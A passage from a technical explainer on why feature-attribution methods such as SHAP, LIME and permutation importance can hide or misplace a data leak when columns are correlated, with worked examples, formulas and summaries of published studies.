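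Correlated columns also keep their order if one is clearly more important. In the breast-cancer data, the columns for a tumour's worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar average scores, 0.940 and 0.901. Their order reversed at a rate of 48% across 50 models, close to a coin toss. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ more in importance, and their order reversed at a rate of only 2%. In a set of 32,581 Lending Club loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much. None of the correlated pairs tested in the loan data was unstable.

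Under the theorem, a chart can still describe its own model accurately. If no scores tie, a faithful, complete ranking of one model always exists, and anyone can recompute it. (The general impossibility theorem for attributions, by contrast, applies even to a single fixed model.) But someone looking for a leak also wants to know which columns could have supplied it, and a ranking of one model may identify only the column that happened to get the credit.

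### How lopsided the credit becomes

Caraker and colleagues also predict the size of the winner's advantage in boosted trees. They assume that the favoured column in a correlated group absorbs all the signal it shares with the others. Out of $T$ trees, it then receives $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits, and each other column receives $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio of their scores is

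$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At $\rho=0.9$ this is $1/0.19$, or 5.26. As the correlation approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit.

Measured ratios were much smaller. The researchers trained XGBoost on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features and counted the splits. The table gives their results for $\rho=0.9$. Its last two columns show how a chart would divide a leak with a total mean absolute SHAP of 0.60 between two features at each ratio.

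| Trees | Ratio of splits | Favoured column's bar | Other column's bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 5.26 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 level deep | 1.99 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 levels | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 6 levels | 1.90 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 10 levels | 2.49 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The formula overshoots partly because a single split captures only some of a column's signal. The researchers correct for this by multiplying $\rho^2$ by a constant, about 0.6 for one-level trees, which lowers the prediction to 1.95. The bars are also rough, since the importance per split varied considerably between models, especially with deeper trees.

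In an audit where the best legitimate columns score 0.15 and 0.12, a palliative-care code with a bar of 0.10 ranks fourth, behind the billing category and both legitimate columns. With any of the measured ratios, it would rank second, where a clinician would probably see it. Hiding a recognisable column therefore requires a stronger imbalance than these simulations produced, or more columns sharing the leak. Stronger imbalances do occur. In the malware experiment, some groups of columns in XGBoost lost more than 80% of their attribution after the researchers added exact copies.

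### How often rankings change

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the seed, and compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 columns and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

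According to the paper's introduction, the "most important feature" changed in 68% of the datasets, but the survey did not measure that. A dataset counts as unstable even if the only two columns that swap places are near the bottom of the chart.

The researchers call 68% a lower bound because a pair that truly reverses 10% of the time would pass the test only 32% of the time. However, wide tables also have more pairs that could pass by chance. A pair that reverses only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of passing, so if 50 such pairs were independent, at least one would pass 98% of the time. This probably accounts for some of the difference between narrow and wide tables.

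Explanations of single predictions can change too. In a simulation with five correlated income columns, the researchers trained 25 loan models and looked up the top reason for each refusal. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on the model.

SHAP explanations can also change without retraining. Some versions of SHAP estimate Shapley values from random samples, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that explanations of the same prediction can differ substantially between runs on the same model. Caraker and colleagues compared this variation with the effect of retraining, using neural networks and the breast-cancer data. Repeating the SHAP calculation on one network made 11% of column pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 87% unstable.

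### How far rankings depart from a known order

When two charts disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which is closer to the truth. Cickovic and Serafino compared rankings with a known answer in a simulation for *Explainability in machine learning*, published in June 2026 on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff share their own views. They created two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 columns, one with independent columns and one with correlated columns, where the correlations were mostly weak (median size about 0.20). In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the columns plus noise, so the weights gave the true order of importance.

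The researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the columns using SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one column varies. They repeated this 500 times and measured the rank correlation with the true order for the top ten columns.

The agreement was close to 1 when the columns were independent. With correlated columns, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the model and method, and some runs produced negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important columns fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while columns with little or no true importance moved up.

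The explanation methods may have described the models correctly despite these results. The true order reflects how Cickovic and Serafino generated the data, but a model can predict well by relying on a correlated substitute. A chart that ranks the substitute first may describe the model accurately even though it gets the true order wrong. They also do not report how far apart the weights were. Columns with similar weights swap ranks easily, whereas a leak that nearly reveals the outcome should be harder to displace. Still, the simulation shows that a chart can miss important columns even when most correlations are mild.

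### What averaging does for a leak hunt

Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains many models independently and averages each column's SHAP importance over them. Models that rely more on one column then offset models that rely more on another. DASH changes only the explanation, so the original model can stay in use.

The full method trains 200 models with varied settings and averages up to 30 that are accurate but use different columns. On the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that it raised stability from 0.376 for the best single model to 0.925. Averaging 30 models that differed only in their random seeds reached 0.862 on the same data and matched the full method in simulations with simple linear effects.

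Averaging gives up completeness. If two columns are truly interchangeable, their average scores converge and the ranking should report a tie. Since averages rarely match exactly, the researchers compare the average gap $\bar{D}$ between the two scores with its standard deviation $s$ across $M$ models:

$$Z=\frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}.$$

They treat a $Z$ value below 1.96 as a tie. For example, a gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.10 across 25 models gives $Z=1$, so the columns tie. The researchers look for ties only within groups of correlated columns. This matters because a tie between unrelated columns would not mean that one could replace the other.

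Ranking two columns with similar importance can take many models. By the researchers' formula, keeping the risk of a wrong order to 5% requires about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true gap and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. For worst perimeter and worst area, that is about 120 models. Averages of 25 models still reversed the pair 29.8% of the time. The researchers report no reversals with averages of 50, but they trained only 50 models, so every average probably contained the same ones.

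For finding leaks, knowing that the billing category and the palliative-care code can replace each other is more useful than settling their order. If half the models use only the billing category and half use only the code, each column averages 0.30 across the models, and the code moves from the bottom of the chart to a tie for first place.

With twelve interchangeable columns, averaging over retrained models makes the leak harder to see instead. A single model that favours one of the columns gives it an importance of 0.60, which might attract attention even if the column's name looks harmless. Averaged over many models, each column scores about 0.05, the same as in an even split within one model, and ranks below the legitimate columns. A grouped attribution would again recover the total of 0.60.

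Keeping the separate charts avoids this loss. An auditor can record each column's highest score across the models as well as its average. If two columns are equally likely to get the credit, the chance that the recognisable one never gets it in five models is 1 in 32. With twelve equally likely columns and 25 models, the chance that a particular column never gets it is about 11%.

All of this depends on the recognisable column sometimes getting the most credit. If the billing category is complete but the palliative-care code has gaps, the billing category may get more credit every time. Caraker and colleagues tested a similar case, in which one column determined the outcome apart from noise and another only had a correlation of 0.9 with it. The order of the two columns never changed over 50 repetitions. The weaker column received 6.8% of the credit in the best single model, 7.4% after averaging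 over seeds and 8.9% with the full method. An auditor who retrained the hospital model many times could likewise see the billing category at the top of the chart and the palliative-care code near the bottom every time.

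## Why do two versions of SHAP disagree about the same leak?

Suppose again that a hospital model splits only on the billing category. Changing the palliative-care code in a patient's record wouldn't change the prediction, so interventional SHAP gives the code zero credit. But patients with the code nearly always have the matching billing category, so knowing the code helps a lot in predicting the model's output. Observational SHAP therefore gives the code a share of the billing category's credit.

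### Two ways to fill in an unknown column

Both versions use the same Shapley formula. To find $v(S)$, each fills the columns outside $S$ with many sets of values, runs the model on each set and averages the results. They differ in where these values come from.

When SHAP is given only a patient's palliative-care code, it has to fill in the billing category from other patients. Observational SHAP uses patients who also have the code, so nearly all the categories will be palliative. Interventional SHAP uses all patients, so most of the categories will be for ordinary stays.

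In symbols, let $x$ be the row to explain and $\bar S$ the set of unknown columns. The two value functions are

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The second average uses the joint distribution of the unknown columns, regardless of the known values. The unknown columns keep their relationships with one another and lose only their connection to the known ones. Many papers call the interventional version "marginal".

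As Mohseni and colleagues point out, the gap between the two values is

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)-v_{\text{int}}(S)=\int f(x_S,z)\,\bigl[p(z\mid x_S)-p(z)\bigr]\,dz,$$

where $z$ stands for the values of the unknown columns. If the known and unknown columns are independent, the bracket is zero and the versions agree. A leak and its proxies are strongly dependent, so this is where we should expect the versions to differ. Interventional SHAP also tests the model on combinations of values that no real patient would have, which causes problems of its own.

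### How a column that the model ignores gets credit

Mohseni and colleagues work out the scores for a model with two columns, $B$ and $R$, that uses only $B$. Its prediction is $f(B,R)=g(B)$. For a row with values $b$ and $r$, the observational value function gives

$$v(\emptyset)=\mathbb{E}[g(B)],\quad v(\{R\})=\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r],\quad v(\{B\})=v(\{B,R\})=g(b).$$

There are two orders in which to reveal the columns. If $R$ comes first, the prediction moves from $\mathbb{E}[g(B)]$ to $\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]$, because knowing $R$ changes what we expect $B$ to be. If $R$ comes second, $B$ has already fixed the prediction and $R$ adds nothing. The average of the two steps is

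$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr).$$

Column $B$ gets the rest of the difference between $g(b)$ and the average prediction.

With the interventional value function, revealing $R$ doesn't affect the values SHAP fills in for $B$. So $v(\{R\})$ is still $\mathbb{E}[g(B)]$, both steps are zero, and $\phi_R=0$. This holds for any number of columns, since a column the model ignores can't change any prediction in the averages.

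The observational credit for $R$ depends on how much information $R$ carries about $B$. If $R$ determines $B$ completely, $\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]$ equals $g(b)$ and the two columns split the credit equally, which is the $1/m$ result for $m=2$. If $R$ is independent of $B$, $R$ receives no credit.

### One leak and one proxy

Let $L$ be a leaked flag and $P$ a proxy for it. Each is 1 in half the rows, and they agree in 90% of rows. We want to explain a row where both are 1.

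The first model simply outputs $L$. Its average prediction is 0.50 and its prediction for this row is 1, so SHAP divides 0.50 between the flag and the proxy. Under observational SHAP, revealing $P$ first raises the expected prediction from 0.50 to 0.90, and revealing it second adds nothing, so the proxy gets the average, 0.20. The flag adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so it gets 0.30. Under interventional SHAP, the flag adds 0.50 in either order and the proxy adds nothing.

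If the model outputs $P$ instead, the two columns swap scores.

| Model outputs | Interventional score of $L$ | Interventional score of $P$ | Observational score of $L$ | Observational score of $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $P$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The bars on a SHAP chart average the absolute scores over all rows, including the 10% where $L$ and $P$ disagree. In those rows, observational SHAP gives the column the model uses a score of magnitude 0.70 and the other column a score of magnitude 0.20 with the opposite sign. The averages are therefore 0.34 for the column the model uses and 0.20 for the other, compared with 0.50 and 0 under interventional SHAP.

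The observational scores also depend on the dataset. Mohseni and colleagues prove that an unused column's score can change sign between datasets even when the model stays the same. If $L$ and $P$ agreed in only 10% of another hospital's rows, the unused column's score in our row would be −0.20. A bar chart plots absolute values, so it would not show the reversal, but it would show a weaker association. With 60% agreement, the unused column's bar would shrink from 0.20 to 0.05.

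### What this means for finding the leak

If the model uses the leaked column directly, both versions show it on the chart. Interventional SHAP gives it the longer bar, 0.50 against 0.34 in the example, and gives none of its credit to proxies that the model ignores. Observational SHAP shares some of the column's credit with those proxies, and the share grows with the number of proxies.

The model may instead use only the proxy and not the leaked column, which can happen when a tree program keeps splitting on the billing category rather than the palliative-care code. Interventional SHAP then gives the leaked column exactly zero, while observational SHAP gives it 0.20. If the table also had legitimate columns scoring 0.15 and 0.12, with additive effects and no connection to the leak, the leaked column would rank second on the observational chart and last on the interventional one.

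However, observational SHAP also gives credit to a leaked column that the model doesn't use, even when nothing is wrong with the model. For example, suppose a column marks exactly those patients who died, but the model uses only information from the day of admission. Its average prediction is 0.02 over all patients and 0.20 over those who later died. If we treat the legitimate columns as a single player, the formula gives the death column ½(0.20 − 0.02) = 0.09 for a patient who died. If a better model, still using only legitimate information, raises the average prediction for those patients to 0.40 and leaves the overall average at 0.02, the death column's score rises to 0.19. This happens because the predictions of any model that predicts deaths well will correlate with a record of deaths.

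When observational SHAP gives a nonzero score to a leaked column that the model doesn't use, the auditor has a reason to check whether the columns it does use, which the interventional chart lists, would be available at prediction time. The score alone doesn't prove that the leak has reached the model.

Developers often respond to a leak by deleting the column, but its proxies may remain. In the example, deleting $L$ would leave only $P$ to receive credit, so both versions would give $P$ 0.50 and neither would show $L$. If $P$ looks like a routine administrative column, neither chart would appear to show a leak. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the same weakness in attempts to make a model fair by removing a protected attribute such as gender, since other columns can still encode it.

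### Scoring a column that the model never had

An auditor who still has the deleted column can add it back as a player without retraining the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show how this works in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using data on 25,535 people from an American health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), which is closely related to waist circumference.

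Interventional SHAP gave BMI no importance. The researchers then computed observational SHAP twice. With only the model's four inputs as players, the scores differed slightly from the interventional ones. With BMI as a fifth player, BMI received credit and the other columns became relatively less important, although the model was the same. The researchers suggest adding an omitted column in this way to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive column that its developers left out. They add that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find substitutes for a column.

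In the $L$ and $P$ example, adding the deleted flag back would give it an observational score of 0.20, the same as if it had stayed in the table unused. The false alarm is also still possible, because the death column in the previous example would score 0.09 whether or not the model had been given it.

Ferrara describes a related test for protected attributes, which trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the first model's Shapley values. If the classifier does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. An auditor could try this with a deleted leak. When $P$ is the only input, its score is +0.50 or −0.50, and the sign gives the correct value of $L$ in 90% of rows. But a leak, unlike gender, nearly gives away the outcome, so the Shapley values of any accurate model would help to predict the leak.

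### The argument for the interventional version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational value function. Because that function is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the columns as independent, which in practice produces interventional scores.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. It treats the model's inputs as causes of its output. To find out what one input does, we set it by hand and see how the output changes. Setting one input doesn't change the others, even if the facts behind them are related. If someone types a palliative-care code into the model's input, the billing category stays as it was. The unknown columns should therefore keep their usual distribution, as the interventional version assumes. That version is named for intervening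 on an input.

The argument assumes only that the model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the columns affect one another in reality. Janzing and colleagues illustrate it with two binary columns that always match and a model that outputs the first. Observational SHAP gives the second column a score of $x_1/2-1/4$, which is +0.25 or −0.25, even though the model never uses it. They warn that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the observational values more accurately are moving away from the right answer.

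This reasoning suits leaks well, because a leaked column going blank in real use is much like an intervention: only the leak changes, and the other columns keep their values. Interventional SHAP doesn't reproduce that change exactly, though, because it replaces the column with random past values, while the deployed model receives the default value $b$.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proposes a method that can come closer, Baseline Shapley, which fills the unknown columns from one fixed reference row. An auditor could use the patient's own record as the reference, with only the leaked column set to its default. The leak's score is then the full change, $f(x,l)-f(x,b)$, where $l$ is the leaked column's recorded value, $b$ is its default, and $x$ now stands for the other columns. With a default of 0, the score in our row is 1.00 for the model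 that outputs $L$. For the model that outputs $P$, it is zero, as in the interventional version.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to the observational version. In one of their examples, the model outputs $y^2$ and ignores $x$. A very rare row has $x=5$ and $y=5$, and in all other rows $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2. The rare row's prediction is about 22.5 above average. Either value is enough to identify the row, so observational SHAP gives $x$ half of that, about 11.25, the same as $y$.

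They found the same effect in data on 442 diabetes patients. A linear model used only three of the ten columns, but observational SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that a fairness auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden column.

Their results also show how much the estimation method matters. The most direct way to compute an observational average is to use past rows that match the known values exactly. But if every patient has a unique value in every column, knowing any one column picks out a single row. The first column revealed then gets all the credit, so averaged over all orders, every column gets an equal share. In a table with ten such columns, a leaked column would get a tenth of the credit no matter how strongly the model relied on it. Matching rows approximately avoids this, but the researchers found that the scores changed with how close a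 match they required.

### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. The interventional version depends on how the model behaves on unrealistic rows, which may have little to do with what it learned from real ones. The observational version needs a description of how every subset of columns relates to the rest. A wide table has far too many subsets for this, so analysts approximate, and the explanation then depends on the approximation as well as the model.

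The analyst must also decide which columns count as players. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive column with a perfect but harmless-looking substitute. Two audits of effectively the same model would give different scores if one counted only one of these columns and the other counted both. The same thing happens with real data in the BMI example.

Kumar and colleagues attribute one proposed solution to Frye and co-workers: average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose the palliative-care code $L$ leads to the billing category $P$, and the model uses only $P$. The code always comes first and raises the expected prediction from 0.50 to 0.90, so it receives 0.40 of the credit. The billing category receives the remaining 0.10. The code, which has the more recognisable name, would therefore appear at the top of the chart even though the model ignores it.

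That is the most helpful result so far for finding a leak, but the auditor has to know that the code leads to the billing category, and an auditor who knows that may not need the chart. Kumar and colleagues object more generally that the scores depend too much on what the analyst already knows.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead proposes multiplying each prediction by how common the row is, then dividing that product among the columns. A column is certain to get zero credit only if it affects neither the prediction nor how common the row is. In our example, an unused leak would still get credit, because rows in which $L$ and $P$ disagree are rare.

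### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues respond that which version is right depends on what the reader wants to know. Interventional scores are "true to the model" because they describe what this particular model does with its inputs. Observational scores are "true to the data" because they also reflect how the columns are related.

A linear model shows the difference clearly. The interventional score of column $i$ is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. In one of the researchers' simulations, the model is $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, every column has an average of 0, and the row to explain is (1, 1, 1). The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$ and a joint normal distribution, the observational scores are 1, $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the scores of the two correlated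 columns both approach 2.5.

The researchers illustrated being true to the model with data on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's columns by SHAP score. They then replaced up to ten columns with their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and tracked the drop in predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

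The test's design guaranteed that result. The model is linear on the scale used in the test, so a column's interventional score is exactly how much the prediction falls when that column is set to its average. The observational ranking could at best have tied. Still, the test shows that an applicant can use interventional scores to see which changes would affect this lender's decision.

For the data side, the researchers used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few columns from a correlated group and ignore the others. Observational SHAP ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top than interventional SHAP did, because it gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had ignored.

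But interventional SHAP did about as well once the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients across correlated columns. Training the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours. An auditor who suspects that a model uses a proxy in place of a leaked column could also train an elastic net on the full table. The leaked column would then be more likely to have a nonzero coefficient, in which case interventional SHAP would show the column.

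A leak audit has both purposes. The interventional chart shows which columns the model uses, so it is the better guide to what will go wrong when certain columns are blank. The observational chart may be more helpful for working out where a suspiciously good model gets its information, although it gives some credit to an unused leak in any accurate model.

Researchers still haven't settled on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version "standard" and sets the interventional one aside, but the most widely used SHAP software mostly computes the interventional version.

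### What common software computes

The SHAP package's explainer for tree models computes interventional scores if it has background data, and its documentation cites Janzing and colleagues to support this approach. Without background data, it uses the tree-path method, which follows the branches of the trees. Version 0.47, released in March 2025, made this automatic choice an explicit setting called "auto". The change list for the SHAP 0.53.0 release candidate includes no new default.

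*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that supplying background data led to interventional scores several years ago. KernelSHAP, which works with any kind of model, also produces interventional scores in practice, although Kumar and colleagues point out that its definition is observational.

The default method varies by tool. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, uses the tree-path method unless the user asks for the interventional one. XGBoost's built-in SHAP function uses QuadratureTreeSHAP, the algorithm that shapiq uses for its tree-path scores.

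| Tool | What it computes by default |
|---|---|
| SHAP tree explainer with background data | Interventional |
| SHAP tree explainer without background data | Tree-path |
| KernelSHAP | Interventional, as an approximation |
| shapiq tree explainer | Tree-path |
| XGBoost's built-in function | Tree-path |

None of these defaults is a full observational calculation. For linear models, users can get one by selecting SHAP's Impute option, which fills in unknown columns from their correlations with the known ones.

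### Why the tree-path method can differ from both

Kumar and colleagues classify the tree-path method as observational, but it can give results that match neither definition. Suppose a model outputs 1 when $L$ and $P$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. As before, each column is 1 in half the rows, and the two columns agree in 90% of rows. The average prediction is 0.45, so in a row where both are 1, SHAP divides the remaining 0.55 between them. The two columns are interchangeable in both the model and the data, so interventional and observational SHAP both give 0.275 to each.

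Now suppose the model is a tree that splits on $L$ first and splits on $P$ only if $L$ is 1. If only $L$ is known, the method follows the branch to the second split. Of the training rows that reached that split, 90% have $P=1$, so the value is 0.90, which is the observational answer. If only $P$ is known, the method sends half the weight down each branch of the split on $L$, so the value is 0.50, which is the interventional answer.

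Averaging over the two orders gives $L$ a score of 0.475 and $P$ a score of 0.075. A tree that tests $P$ first makes the same prediction for every row, but the two scores are swapped. The leaked column's bar could therefore be long or short depending on which column the training program happened to put first.

Sundararajan and Najmi report that they asked Scott Lundberg, SHAP's lead developer, what the method assumes about the data. He replied that the columns follow "the distribution generated by the tree". This distribution leaves out any relationship between columns that the tree's splits don't capture. The tree-path chart therefore won't show an auditor a leak that the tree doesn't use.

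### The background data matters too

Even two interventional charts of the same model can disagree if they use different background data. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* shows this with a simulated shipwreck in which all women and children survive and no men do. In the leak example, the flag's score for the model that outputs $L$ is 0.50 when half the background rows have $L=1$. If every background row has $L=1$, the score for our row drops to zero, because replacing its flag with a background value never changes the flag.

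An auditor could cause this by accident, for instance by taking the background data from a palliative-care ward. The sample may also be small, because the SHAP component that supplies replacement values keeps at most 100 background rows by default. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0 added a log message that appears when the software has cut the data down.

A hundred background rows can be too few for a rare leak. Suppose 2% of patients have the palliative-care code and the model outputs 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. With all patients as background data, the code's mean absolute SHAP is about 0.039. A random sample of 100 patients has a 13% chance of including nobody with the code. If that sample is the background, patients without the code get a score of zero instead of −0.02, and the code's mean absolute SHAP falls by about half, to 0.020.

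## What happens when an explainer tests rows that could not exist?

Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown columns without considering the known ones, so it can combine one patient's length of stay with another's discharge date and produce a patient who could not exist. Researchers call this an off-manifold row, meaning one whose combination of values rarely or never occurs in real data. Permutation importance and LIME create such rows too. All three methods use the model's predictions on these rows to score the columns.

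### How three methods invent a patient

Suppose a table records how many days each patient spent in hospital and on which day of the stay a doctor wrote the discharge summary. Doctors always write the summary on the last day, so the two columns match in every row. Nobody knows either value on the day of admission, so both columns are leaks in a model that runs on that day.

| Row | Days in hospital | Day of discharge summary |
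|---|---|---|
| Patient A (real) | 0 | 0 |
| Patient B (real) | 9 | 9 |
| Permutation importance gives A the summary day of B | 0 | 9 |
| Interventional SHAP keeps A's days and takes the summary day from B | 0 | 9 |
| LIME adds random noise to both of A's values | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The first two artificial patients left on the day they arrived, but each has a discharge summary from day nine. The patient LIME generated has a discharge summary dated before admission.

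*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives other examples, such as people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) points out that shuffling a pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

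Hooker and Mentch expect LIME to avoid testing impossible rows because it stays close to the original row. But *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME changes each column independently, so its altered copies can still be impossible. For example, if two columns always match, changing them independently, even slightly, breaks the match.

An explainer that stays close to the original row can also miss a leak. Suppose a model's prediction jumps when the summary day passes five. For a patient at day zero, the summary day in LIME's closest copies never passes five, so the column scores about zero for that patient.

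### Why the predictions for these rows are arbitrary

Training data constrain a model's predictions only where there are rows to learn from. Let $D$ be the days in hospital and $W$ the day of the summary, and suppose that a model predicts the risk of death as

$$f(D,W)=0.02D+k(W-D).$$

For every real patient $W=D$, so the last term is zero and the prediction is the same for any $k$. No test on real rows can distinguish between these models. Interventional SHAP gives them different scores, though, because in some of its artificial rows $W \neq D$. If the average stay is four days, a patient who stayed nine days has a prediction 0.10 above average, which SHAP divides as follows.

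| $k$ | Score of days in hospital | Score of summary day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −4.90 | 5.00 |

The example follows an argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020). When columns obey a fixed relationship, adding a multiple of that relationship to the model doesn't change any prediction for a real row. A penalty on large coefficients would rule out $k=1$. Without that penalty, a few recording errors that make $W$ differ from $D$ could determine $k$.

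Scores like those in the last row do occur. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of columns to 506 records of Boston house prices. For one house, the model predicted a value of 6.0 (the average is about 22.5), but SHAP gave the property-tax column a score of 448. Scores for the highway-access column went down to about −400. One of the artificial rows used to compute the house's score had a predicted price of −1,000.

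A column can even get credit when the model's output never changes on real data. In an example by Mase and colleagues, three yes/no columns have seven equally common combinations, and the eighth, (1, 1, 0), is impossible. A function outputs 1 for the impossible combination and 0 for every real row. For the row (0, 0, 0), interventional SHAP still gives the columns scores of −0.024, −0.024 and +0.048.

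A leaked column is more likely to go unnoticed when extrapolation inflates the scores of harmless columns, because they can then outrank it. If extrapolation inflates the leaked column's own score, the leak becomes easier to see.

### How replacement can shrink a leak's score

Extrapolation can also lower the leak's own score. Suppose 10% of patients are on the cancer ward, 2% of all patients have a palliative-care code, and everyone with the code is on that ward. Suppose also that the code matches the outcome exactly. One model outputs 1 if the patient has the code. Another outputs 1 only if the patient has the code and is on the cancer ward, as a tree might if it splits on the ward first. The models agree on every real patient because nobody on another ward has the code.

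Take a patient with the code. Both models predict 1, which is 0.98 above the average of 0.02. In the first model, interventional SHAP gives all 0.98 to the code. In the second, the code's effect depends on the ward. When SHAP knows only the code, it takes the ward from a random patient, and 90% of the time this puts the patient on another ward, where the model outputs 0. Revealing the code first therefore raises the average prediction only from 0.02 to 0.10. Revealing it after the ward raises it from 0.02 to 1. The code's score is

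$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.10-0.02)+(1-0.02)\bigr]=0.53,$$

and the ward gets the other 0.45.

The code's bar, averaged over all patients, falls from 0.039 in the first model to 0.021 in the second, while the ward's bar rises from zero to 0.018. Permutation importance, measured as the rise in the error rate, gives the same four numbers. In a larger additive model, a legitimate column with a bar of 0.03 would rank below the code in the first case and above it in the second.

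The score can fall further if the tree tests several characteristics that every patient with the code shares. If there are three such characteristics and all are uncommon, the prediction rises substantially only once the code and all three are known, so the code gets about a quarter of the credit.

### Simulations in which the true order is known

Hooker and colleagues measured how far extrapolation distorts permutation importance by generating data from a known formula:

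$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\epsilon.$$

The values in each column were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise $\epsilon$ was small. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be correlated, with the correlation parameter set to either 0 or 0.9. The researchers trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 rows, ranked the columns, and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

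With independent columns, all three models reproduced the true order. With the correlation at 0.9, the linear regression still did so, but the forest and the neural network inflated the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and often ranked them above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient. In another version, the researchers lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8. More data reduced the inflation, but when the correlation was strong, some inflation remained even with 5,000 rows.

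A simpler simulation shows the cause. The outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ has no effect but is strongly correlated with $x_1$. Real rows therefore lie near the diagonal, where the two values are similar. If a row has both values at 0.1 and shuffling changes $x_2$ to 0.9, the right prediction is still 0.1, but there are hardly any training rows nearby. Each tree has to use a leaf whose training rows come from one end of the diagonal or the other, so some trees will predict about 0.1 and others about 0.9. If half do each, the forest predicts 0.5, and the irrelevant $x_2$ gets credit for a change of 0.4.

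Neural networks extrapolate less predictably. The researchers trained 100 of them on data from this simulation, and the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the diagonal.

The linear regression did well because the true relationship was linear, so its slopes remained correct outside the data. Linear models can also extrapolate badly, as the Boston regression shows. Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation affected the random forest much less than the regression on the Boston data. A forest averages outcomes from its training rows, so it cannot predict a price of −1,000.

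Hooker and colleagues judge the scores against the true relationship, which they distinguish from a "model audit" that describes how a fixed model behaves. In their simpler simulation, the forest does respond to $x_2$ in the empty corners, so an auditor could call the score accurate. But the score would describe behaviour that has no effect on predictions for real rows.

### Scores that refit a model

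The researchers recommend four alternatives. Each needs a second model, either to predict the outcome again or to generate realistic values for the column being tested. The table's last column gives the expected score in a linear model, where $\beta$ is the tested column's coefficient and $\delta_i$ is the part of its value in row $i$ that the other columns cannot predict.

| Score | What happens to the column | New outcome model? | Approximate score |
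|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional importance | Takes new values that fit the rest of the row | No | $2\beta^2\sum\delta_i^2$ |
| Drop-column importance | Disappears | Yes | $\beta^2\sum\delta_i^2$ |
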